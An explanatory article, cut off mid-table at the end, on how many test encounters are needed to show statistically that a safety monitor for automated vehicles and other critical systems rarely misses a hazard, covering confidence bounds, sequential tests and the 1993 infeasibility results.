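# How much testing it takes to show that a safety monitor rarely misses a hazard

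## What a miss rate is and how low it must be

A safety monitor is a component that watches an automated system while it runs and raises an alarm when a hazard arises or when an assumption behind the system's safety fails. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have monitors, and developers of self-driving cars use them to catch errors in the software that interprets camera images. The monitor failure that matters most for safety is a miss, in which a hazard arises and the alarm comes too late or not at all. Anyone who relies on a monitor wants evidence that misses are rare, and the rarer they have to be, the more testing it takes to show that they are.

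Suppose a car finds obstacles with a front camera and a neural network, a program trained on labelled images to mark vehicles and people. As contrast drops at dusk, the network stops marking a stationary car in the lane ahead. The planning software receives an empty list of objects and keeps the car at the same speed. A monitor running alongside the network can catch the error by checking something other than the list. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that uses the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness and blur to predict whether the object detector is likely to be wrong. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car can brake or hand control to a simpler backup.

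Engineers call the pairing of a monitor with a backup controller run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the F-16 went into a dive. The pilot could not respond to the spoken warnings in the cockpit. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system then detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

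### Encounters, misses and false alarms

A hazard encounter is an occasion when the monitor should raise an alarm. Reliability engineers call this a demand. In the car, a hazard encounter begins when the camera loses the obstacle, so the many stopped cars that the network marks correctly do not count. A miss, or false negative, is a hazard encounter in which the monitor does not raise an alarm early enough to help.

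The time limit for an alarm can be short. In the stopped-car scenario that Salvi and colleagues analyse, the tracking software drops a car after the detector fails to find it in nine consecutive frames, and five more such frames lead to a crash. At the ten frames per second they use, those five frames last half a second. A correct alarm that comes later still counts as a miss. A false negative by the object detector, such as failing to detect a car, creates the hazard encounter, but a miss occurs only if the monitor fails to flag that error in time.

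The miss rate, m, is the probability that the monitor misses a hazard in a single encounter with one. A false alarm is an alarm with no hazard behind it. A monitor that alarms all the time has a miss rate of zero, but a car that braked at every alarm would then be useless. Developers can lower the miss rate by making a monitor more sensitive, but only until the false alarms become intolerable. In the benchmark of Salvi and colleagues, the monitor that missed the fewest hazardous errors also raised needless alarms on 77% of the images.

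### Per encounter and per hour

The hazardous-miss frequency, the number of misses per hour or mile of operation, is the miss rate multiplied by the frequency of hazard encounters. In a city taxi whose camera loses an obstacle once an hour, a monitor that misses 1 in 10,000 encounters produces one miss in 10,000 hours. On an empty motorway, where the camera loses an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the same monitor produces one miss in 10 million hours. A low hazardous-miss frequency therefore doesn't show that the miss rate is low, because hazards may just have been rare.

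The hazardous-miss frequency can fall while the miss rate rises. If engineers retrain the camera's network and it stops making mistakes in easy cases, encounters become rarer, but the remaining ones may be in cases that are hard for the monitor too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that a failure rate over time suits a system that actively controls a dangerous process. The probability of failure on demand is more appropriate for a system that acts only when another one gets into trouble, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. A perception monitor is the second kind of system, but the public cares about harm per hour or per mile, so its probability of failure on demand has to be converted into one of those rates.

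### From a system target to a required miss rate

The conversion starts from the whole vehicle and works down:

frequency of harmful misses = frequency of hazard encounters × miss rate × share of misses that cause harm

With F for the tolerable frequency of harmful misses, h for the frequency of encounters and s for the harmful share, the requirement on the monitor is

m ≤ F / (h × s)

*Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, from the automation supplier Omron, gives the same rule without the last factor: the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate.

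If the camera loses an obstacle once per 100 hours, one miss in ten does harm, and the target is 10⁻⁷ harmful misses per hour (one in ten million hours), then the miss rate m can be at most 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴, or 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. A monitor at that limit has a hazardous-miss frequency of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nine out of ten of those misses cause no harm.

Every input needs its own evidence, because an error in any of them carries over to the required miss rate. If the camera actually loses an obstacle every 10 hours, the monitor has to be ten times better, at 10⁻⁵. The harmful share is probably the hardest input to estimate, since it depends on whether the obstacle was in the car's path and whether the camera found it again in time. Salvi and colleagues avoid estimating it by setting it to 1. They assume a stopped car every 500 metres and a speed of 40 km/h, so one comes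 up in 0.22% of frames, and they put the detector's hazardous error rate at 23%. The product is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame before any monitor acts. At ten frames per second, that would be about 18 crashes an hour, which no real car has. Most of the excess presumably comes from counting a single missed frame as a crash when the tracker tolerates nine. Such cautious assumptions are safe, but they can push the required miss rate far below what the car needs.

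The target of 10⁻⁷ is close to a figure in European law. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, requires an automated driving system to monitor itself by detecting when its operating conditions no longer hold and diagnosing its own faults. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle, though manufacturers may justify other measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking and did not change the footnote. Not every harmful miss kills, but the running example is still generous, because it allows one monitor as many harmful misses per hour as the footnote suggests for deaths from all causes. If ten separate hazards had to share the 10⁻⁷ equally, the monitor's limit would drop to 1 miss in 100,000 encounters.

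### The figures in the standards

IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. It has one scale for functions that act on demand and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both scales. The 61508 Association's slides, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), give the factor by which an on-demand function at each level cuts the risk.

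| Integrity level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

On the on-demand scale, a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ lies on the border between levels 3 and 4. However, that scale is for functions that face at most one demand a year, according to a technical document by the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. A car with one encounter per 100 hours passes that limit after 100 hours of driving. On the hourly scale, the example's 10⁻⁶ misses per hour lie on the border between levels 1 and 2, so the same monitor rates two levels lower. The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree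 for a function that faces about one demand a year and give increasingly different levels as demands become more frequent.

An integrity level is a requirement that can be set without anyone measuring the actual failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to show that the function's software meets it. Instead, the standard mostly recommends development methods.

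Civil aviation uses a smaller number. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wants any failure condition that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft, which it calls catastrophic, to have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this number to work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. The authority then assumed at most 100 different catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

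The limit for one failure condition is 10⁻⁹, but the FAA does not accept the number alone as proof. The design must also ensure that no single failure leads to catastrophe. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 0.1 chance of one such failure in 30 years. Car fleets are much larger. At 10⁻⁷ harmful misses per hour, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have 30 harmful misses every year.

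### What a test samples

A monitor's true miss rate, m, depends on the conditions in which it is used. It is an average over the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the monitor will meet in use. Suppose a monitor misses 1 encounter in 100,000 by day and 4 in 10,000 at night. If a fifth of encounters happen at night, m is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the monitor meets the target of 10⁻⁴. If two fifths do, m rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the monitor no longer meets the target.

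Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in the test record to follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in future use. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. That combination never occurred in the operating history, so the record shows no failures. In a new application where the combination occasionally occurs, the software fails each time.

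Tests must also be independent: given the true miss rate, the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. A hundred frames of the same parked lorry in the same fog are nearer to one test than to a hundred. Daniels and Tudor doubt that software often satisfies this condition, because most programs carry something over from one run to the next. They describe a counter that works for 65,535 runs, then wraps round to zero and produces an error. A tester who stopped just before the error would have seen no failures. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program always fails on the same faulty input, but the time at which that input arrives is random. To deal with memory between runs, they restrict the statistics to functions that start each demand from a known state, as many reactor protection systems do, or that engineers can show to be equivalent to such functions. Engineers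 need to check whether a perception monitor that keeps a history of past frames meets this restriction before they count its successes.

Where the conditions hold, the number of misses k in n encounters follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

P(k misses) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

At the permitted miss rate of m = 10⁻⁴, a monitor would miss one hazard on average in n = 10,000 encounters. It would have a 37% chance of missing none, a 37% chance of missing exactly one, and a 26% chance of missing two or more. A monitor with twice the permitted miss rate would still have a 14% chance of missing none.

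For misses over time the matching formula is the Poisson distribution. If misses come at a constant average frequency λ per hour, then in T hours

P(k misses) = (λT)ᵏ × e^(−λT) / k!

The binomial distribution approaches the Poisson distribution when there are many encounters and the miss rate is small. In the running example, 10,000 encounters take a million hours and λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the expected number of misses, λT, is 1 and the probability of no misses is again 37%.

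### What 95% confidence means

The true miss rate, m, can't be observed directly. The observed share of misses, k/n, is an estimate of m that can be well above or below it. An upper confidence bound is computed from the same data with an allowance for chance. For example, the shares published by Salvi and colleagues imply that their benchmark had 13 images with a hazardous error, of which the neural-network monitor flagged 11. (Their own monitor, which raised needless alarms on only 3% of images, flagged none.) The neural network's observed share of misses is therefore 2 in 13, or 15%. Its 95% upper bound is 41%, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 41% would still produce two misses or fewer in one such test out of twenty. This bound assumes that the 13 images are independent and typical of the road.

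The 95% confidence level means that if testers repeated the whole campaign many times with fresh encounters, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would be at or above the true miss rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the one bound they have.

Suppose a supplier has 1,000 monitor designs, each with a true miss rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, slightly above the target of 10⁻⁴. Each design faces 30,000 encounters and passes if it misses none, which puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate just under 10⁻⁴. About 37 designs pass by luck, although none meets the target. The procedure has still worked as specified, because it gave a wrong bound in fewer than 5% of the 1,000 campaigns.

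An assessor needs a prior to calculate the probability that m is below 10⁻⁴ given the test results. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed about m before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this Bayesian approach because it gives a single probability for the event of interest. They expect it to agree with the classical bound to within an order of magnitude, unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

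## What zero observed misses prove

A monitor that catches all 1,000 hazards in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. One that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of catching them all. But a clean record does count against high miss rates, because a monitor that misses 1 hazard in 100 on average would catch all 1,000 in only about one of every 23,000 such tests.

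### The rule of three

If the miss rate is m, the monitor catches a single hazard with probability 1 − m. For independent encounters these probabilities multiply, so the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. At the running example's limit of m = 10⁻⁴, this chance is 90% after 1,000 encounters and about 5% after 30,000. To find the exact length of a test at 95% confidence, set the chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

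(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For m = 10⁻⁴ the result is 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 encounters. A monitor with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ or more has at most a 5% chance of passing it.

Since ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m when m is small, n is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. At 99% confidence, ln(0.01) = −4.605 replaces ln(0.05), and n is about 4.6/m.

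| Miss rate to show | Encounters without a miss, 95% confidence | Encounters without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The formula is the same whatever the system does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same 2,995 cases for software that reads amounts and account numbers from documents. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lengthens the test by only 54%, but showing a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

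These numbers hold only if testers draw the encounters at random from the operational profile. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) call this statistical testing and say no other kind of testing supports a direct estimate of reliability.

### When the test contains misses

One miss does not make the data useless, but it raises the bound. The method of Clopper and Pearson, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation, finds the miss rate U at which k misses or fewer would occur in only 5% of tests:

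P(k misses or fewer in n encounters, if m = U) = 0.05

For k = 0, this is the equation above. For larger k, software solves it numerically. The 41% bound for the neural-network monitor in Salvi and colleagues' benchmark is a Clopper-Pearson bound.

The Poisson approximation takes less work because the upper bound is a multiplier divided by n, and the multiplier depends only on the number of misses and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is 3.00 for no misses, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. At 99%, it is 4.61, 6.64, 8.41 and 10.05. The approximation stays accurate even at fairly high rates. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45, 77, 105 or 132 runs of a simulated robot if there are zero, one, two or three failures. The Poisson approximation gives 47, 78, 107 and 134.

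With one miss, the running example needs 47,437 encounters instead of 29,956. The observed miss rate is then 1 in 47,437, less than a quarter of the 10⁻⁴ limit. The observed rate has to be well below the limit to show with confidence that the true rate is no higher than the limit.

### Good monitors that fail the test

The 5% limit applies only to the chance that a bad monitor passes. A good monitor can still have a high chance of failing a zero-miss test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. One with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one test in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would need a miss rate 58 times lower than the permitted rate.

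Allowing some misses in a longer test improves the odds:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show 10⁻⁴ at 95% | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,437 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 62,956 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,535 | 46% | 99% |

If a monitor misses hazards at a tenth of the allowed rate, allowing one miss in the test is probably worth the extra 17,481 encounters. A monitor that misses at half the allowed rate is much harder to approve, because a 95% chance of passing requires about 314,000 encounters and an allowance of 22 misses. A zero-miss test is the shortest test that can succeed, but a developer who plans for one is relying on the monitor being far better than required.

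### Why the choice of inequality matters

Many certification methods for machine learning use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial distribution. It limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean. For the observed share of misses it gives

P(observed share ≤ m − d) ≤ e^(−2nd²)

In a test without misses, the observed share is zero, so d equals m and the right-hand side becomes e^(−2nm²). Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / (2m²), or about 1.5/m². For m = 10⁻⁴, that is 150 million encounters, 5,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

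Hoeffding's inequality is correct but extremely loose for rare events. When the miss rate m is at the limit of 10⁻⁴, the chance of 29,956 encounters without a miss is 5%, but the inequality gives an upper bound of 99.94%. It is this loose because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including fair coin tosses, whose average fluctuates far more than the share of rare misses. A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.0001 for an encounter at this miss rate.

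Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compared the two bounds on detectors that may abstain when unsure. They needed a strict confidence level because they searched over many thresholds. At that level, certifying an error rate of at most 10% from error-free examples required 380 examples with Hoeffding's inequality and 73 with the exact bound. Certifying 5% required 1,520 and 149. With only 200 examples available, even a perfect detector could not have been certified at either rate using Hoeffding's inequality. Across nine simulated settings, the detector could answer in only one under Hoeffding's inequality and in five under the exact bound.

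*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for yes-or-no outcomes always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, so the exact bound is never looser. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial distribution does not apply.

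### The proposal in "Bounding the Black Box"

The difference becomes enormous at aviation's target of 10⁻⁹. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying high-risk AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets the tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. For an emergency-braking camera, the paper sets the limit at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. The paper notes that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but does not calculate it.

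The result is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that processed a million images per second would need 73,000 years to process them. The exact zero-failure test needs 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, which the same computer would finish in 77 minutes.

Levy and Perl could not simply swap one formula for the other, because their method produces probabilities rather than yes-or-no outcomes. They use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of an image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong label on each copy. It then fits a normal curve to these scores to estimate how often a wrong label would cross a set threshold. gRoMA averages these probabilities over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. A developer could avoid both the curve and the inequality by repeatedly drawing a random image, disturbing it once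 and recording whether the network fails. The average failure rate is the same, and the exact bound applies.

Relying on the normal curve is a separate weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, but the most extreme score among 1,000 disturbed copies is typically only a little over three standard deviations out, so 1,000 copies are too few to check whether the curve still fits at six. In one check on a language model with typing errors in its input, Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. They accept that the formal guarantee doesn't hold when the scores aren't normally distributed, and they call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative".

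The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the sampled probability is per disturbed image. At ten frames per second, a camera produces 36,000 images an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

Levy and Perl describe the braking example but do not run it. In a much more modest published demonstration of the tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) used 100 images for each of ten categories and accepted an error of 5 percentage points, 50 million times the aviation figure. It also tightened Hoeffding's inequality by assuming that each image's score lies within five standard deviations of the mean. An unusual image on which the network often fails would break that assumption, and such images are the most important ones to find in a safety test.

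Separating the choice of a limit from its measurement is sensible and doesn't depend on Hoeffding's inequality. The exact bound makes the sample size small enough to process on a computer, but a developer would still need billions of independent images that are typical of the road.

### Testing, repairing and testing again

So far we have assumed that the team fixes the length of the test in advance and runs it once. In practice, a team that sees a miss wants to find the cause, repair the monitor and start again.

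Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up this problem after discussions about the software of a nuclear reactor's main protection system. The utility had offered to show with 99% confidence that the system failed on at most 1 demand in 1,000, by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed. A single failure in 6,636 demands would also have met the statistical target, but the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any failure meant a repair. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test, with no credit for earlier successes.

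That ignores the evidence from the failed test. If a monitor's miss rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ and the team's repairs have no effect, each attempt has a 5% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 51%. The attempts average only 9,500 encounters because most end early with a miss. If the team reports only the last attempt, readers can't distinguish it from a genuine first attempt.

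Littlewood and Wright's alternative keeps every demand and every failure in the count. After each failure, they calculate how many demands, including the earlier ones, would support the original claim with that number of failures. The repaired system must then run without failure until the count reaches that total. They derive the totals from a prior that gives equal weight to every failure probability between 0 and 1, and each total is one lower than the classical count.

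In the reactor example, the first test takes 4,602 demands. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the next test takes 5,635 demands, longer than the original. If it comes on the last demand, the next test takes only 2,033, because the earlier successes still count. Likewise, in the running example, a monitor that misses its 5,000th hazard needs 42,437 more encounters without a miss to reach the total of 47,437.

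Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which replaces the bound on the failure rate with a prediction. Even with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻³, there is a 1% chance that it is higher, and the bound does not limit how much higher. So they require a stated probability that the system will get through a stated number of future demands without failing. With their prior, a system that has survived n demands without a failure has probability (n + 1) / (n + N + 1) of surviving the next N. For a monitor that has just passed the 29,956-encounter test, the probability of no miss in the next 10,000 encounters is 75%.

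The table compares the two rules for the reactor. Littlewood and Wright chose the prediction, a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 demands, so that both rules start with the same test.

| Failures so far | Total demands, bound of 10⁻³ at 99% | Total demands, 99% chance of surviving the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

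Under the prediction rule, the test after any failed test must be longer than the original, even if the failure came on the last demand. Littlewood and Wright think a regulator would want this, since a failure is always bad news.

Both rules assume that repairs leave the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious when a repair works. The authors give no credit for a successful repair because some software faults contribute so little to the failure rate that removing one may hardly help. But a repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, and neither rule covers that case. The problem seems more serious for a monitor based on a neural network, where a repair usually means retraining and can change the monitor's response to hazards it used to catch.

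The order of the tests also matters. For the reactor, it was convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident after another. If a team tests a monitor this way, with all the fog recordings before the night recordings, it has to finish the whole set before applying the rule, because the position of the first miss in a sorted list is little evidence of when a miss would have come in a random order.

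After a miss on a public road, the team also has to consider the harm that further testing might cause. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) model a manufacturer that gains a reward once it has shown its system to be safe and incurs a penalty for each hazardous event on the way. If the reward and the penalty are equal and the manufacturer looks only one period ahead, it should never schedule so many tests that it expects more than one further hazardous event. A miss harms nobody if the team tests the monitor on recorded data instead.

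### Stopping when the numbers look good

The classical 95% guarantee also fails when a team uses the results to decide how long to test. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons of systems that did not differ. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of data and stopping as soon as it showed an improvement led to a false improvement in 16.38% of the simulations. A single planned check would have led to one 2.5% of the time.

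Something similar happens if a team runs 29,956 encounters, sees a miss and extends the test to 47,437. Each total is correct for a test of that fixed length. But the extension gives a monitor exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the team would also extend after a second miss, the chance rises to 9.4%, and if it would extend after a third, to 10.8%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) rule out such extensions for this reason in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, where they apply ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by the limits of a vehicle's intended functions.

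Littlewood and Wright's rule for the bound uses the same extensions. They can defend it because a Bayesian probability depends on the observed results and the prior, not on when the team intended to stop. Anyone who wants the classical guarantee needs a different procedure.

### A test that can stop at any time

One such procedure treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is at least m₀, here 10⁻⁴. Before each encounter the gambler chooses a stake b between 0 and 1. The encounter then changes the capital as follows:

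no miss: multiply the capital by 1 + b × m₀

miss: multiply the capital by 1 − b × (1 − m₀)

If the true miss rate is m, the capital changes on average by a factor of 1 + b × (m₀ − m). When m is at or above m₀, this factor is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, a theorem that *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies to control systems. The team can therefore check the capital after every encounter, stop once it reaches 20, and state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10⁻⁴.

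With a stake of 0.5, each hazard that the monitor catches adds 0.005% to the capital and each miss halves it. If the monitor misses nothing, the capital reaches 20 after 59,917 encounters, and each miss adds about 13,900 encounters to that total. With a stake of 1, the capital reaches 20 after 29,959 encounters without a miss, almost the same number as in the zero-miss test, but a single miss removes 99.99% of the capital.

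The smaller stake is better for a monitor that is good but not superb. A monitor with half the permitted miss rate needs about 195,000 encounters on average to pass with a stake of 0.5, and it is certain to pass if the test goes on long enough. The fixed-length test needs 314,000 encounters to give the same monitor a 95% chance of passing. With this stake, the procedure is the sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945, set to distinguish a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ from one of 5 × 10⁻⁵. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this equivalence for the best choice of stake. In the paper's simulations of AI agents, the betting test gave a false pass at most 4.71% of the time.

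Repairs remain a difficulty, because evidence from testing an earlier version does not guarantee anything about a version that the team has since changed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that testers cannot stop with a guarantee if the failure probability can change arbitrarily between tests. They study the probability that the next test reveals a kind of failure that the team has not seen before, which can only fall. Their betting method gives an upper bound on this probability that holds throughout testing. On records of AI coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability was below 10%. The method suits teams that fix each problem as they find it, but it does not bound the miss rate, because it does not count repeats of a known kind of failure, such as a monitor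 still missing pedestrians in fog after a repair.

A team can avoid assuming anything about its repairs by treating each version as a new monitor, testing it on fresh encounters and dividing the permitted 5% error among the versions. The first version gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625% and so on. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever approving a monitor above the limit is at most 5%, however bad the repairs are. In the running example, the zero-miss test takes 36,887 encounters for the first version, 43,819 for the second and 50,750 for the third. Each repair makes the next test about 6,900 encounters longer.

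## From hazard encounters to hours and miles

The time needed to collect 29,956 hazard encounters depends on where they come from. In the running example, the camera loses an obstacle once per 100 hours of driving. A team that waits for this to happen on the road needs about 3 million hours, or 90 million miles at an average of 30 mph. One car driving day and night would take 342 years, and 100 such cars would take almost three and a half years. If the monitor misses one hazard during the test, the required distance rises to 142 million miles. If its true miss rate is half the permitted rate, the test must cover about 940 million miles for the monitor to have a 95% chance of passing.

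### Why rarer hazards do not shorten a road test

The frequency of encounters makes no difference to the length of a road test. A zero-miss test takes about 3/m encounters, and they arrive at h per hour, so the test takes T = 3 / (m × h) hours. As before, the permitted miss rate is m = F / (h × s), with F the tolerable frequency of harmful misses and s the harmful share. Putting the second formula into the first gives

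T = 3 / (h × F / (h × s)) = 3s / F

and h has disappeared. If encounters become ten times rarer, the monitor may miss ten times as large a share of them, so the test needs a tenth as many. But each one takes ten times as long to arrive.

| Time between encounters | Permitted miss rate | Encounters needed | Hours on the road | Replay at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 3 million | 35 days |
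| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 3 million | 8 hours |

The length of a road test depends only on F and s, the share of misses that do harm. If every miss did harm, or if the team could detect only the harmful ones, the test would take 30 million hours, or 900 million miles. The example needs a tenth of that because the team also counts the nine in ten misses that do no harm. This requires the team to notice harmless misses and to have a sound estimate of s. If s is actually 0.2 instead of 0.1, the test should have lasted 6 million hours, not 3 million.

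The frequency of hazards cancels only if it is the same in the test as in later use. A team that drives where the camera loses obstacles ten times as often needs 300,000 hours instead of 3 million. The shorter test is valid only if the encounters on those routes are as hard, on average, as the ones in ordinary use, which is probably not true of a route chosen for its difficult light.

The last column of the table shows how long the test takes if a team doesn't have to wait for hazards to occur. Replaying 29,956 ten-second recordings takes three and a half days on one computer. Rarer hazards do shorten this kind of test. But if the recordings come from ordinary driving, someone has to drive the 3 million hours first, although the same recordings can then be used to test several monitors. Staging encounters on a track or in simulation avoids the wait, but the team then needs evidence that they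 resemble encounters on the road.

### The infeasibility results of 1993

Two NASA researchers made the best-known case against proving extreme reliability by waiting for failures. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

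P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Butler and Finelli's example requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. At ten inputs per second, the program may fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs, and its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run several copies at once and wait for the first failure, the expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies. That is 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli say fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

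Even 114 years is too short for a convincing test. A system exactly at the limit would run that long on average before its first failure, so 114 years without a failure supports the claim with only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the 10,000 copies would have to run for 342 years without a failure.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether debugging records could replace some of the testing time. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs, then extend the curve to predict the rate after the latest repair. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in 10¹⁴, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other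 five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the tests of a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and by its 130th, 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

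There is an exception in Butler and Finelli's analysis that matters for monitors. If testers can run one input in R hours, whatever the pace of real operation, the expected test time is

D = R × K × t / P

The table gives the result for the same target and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input.

| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
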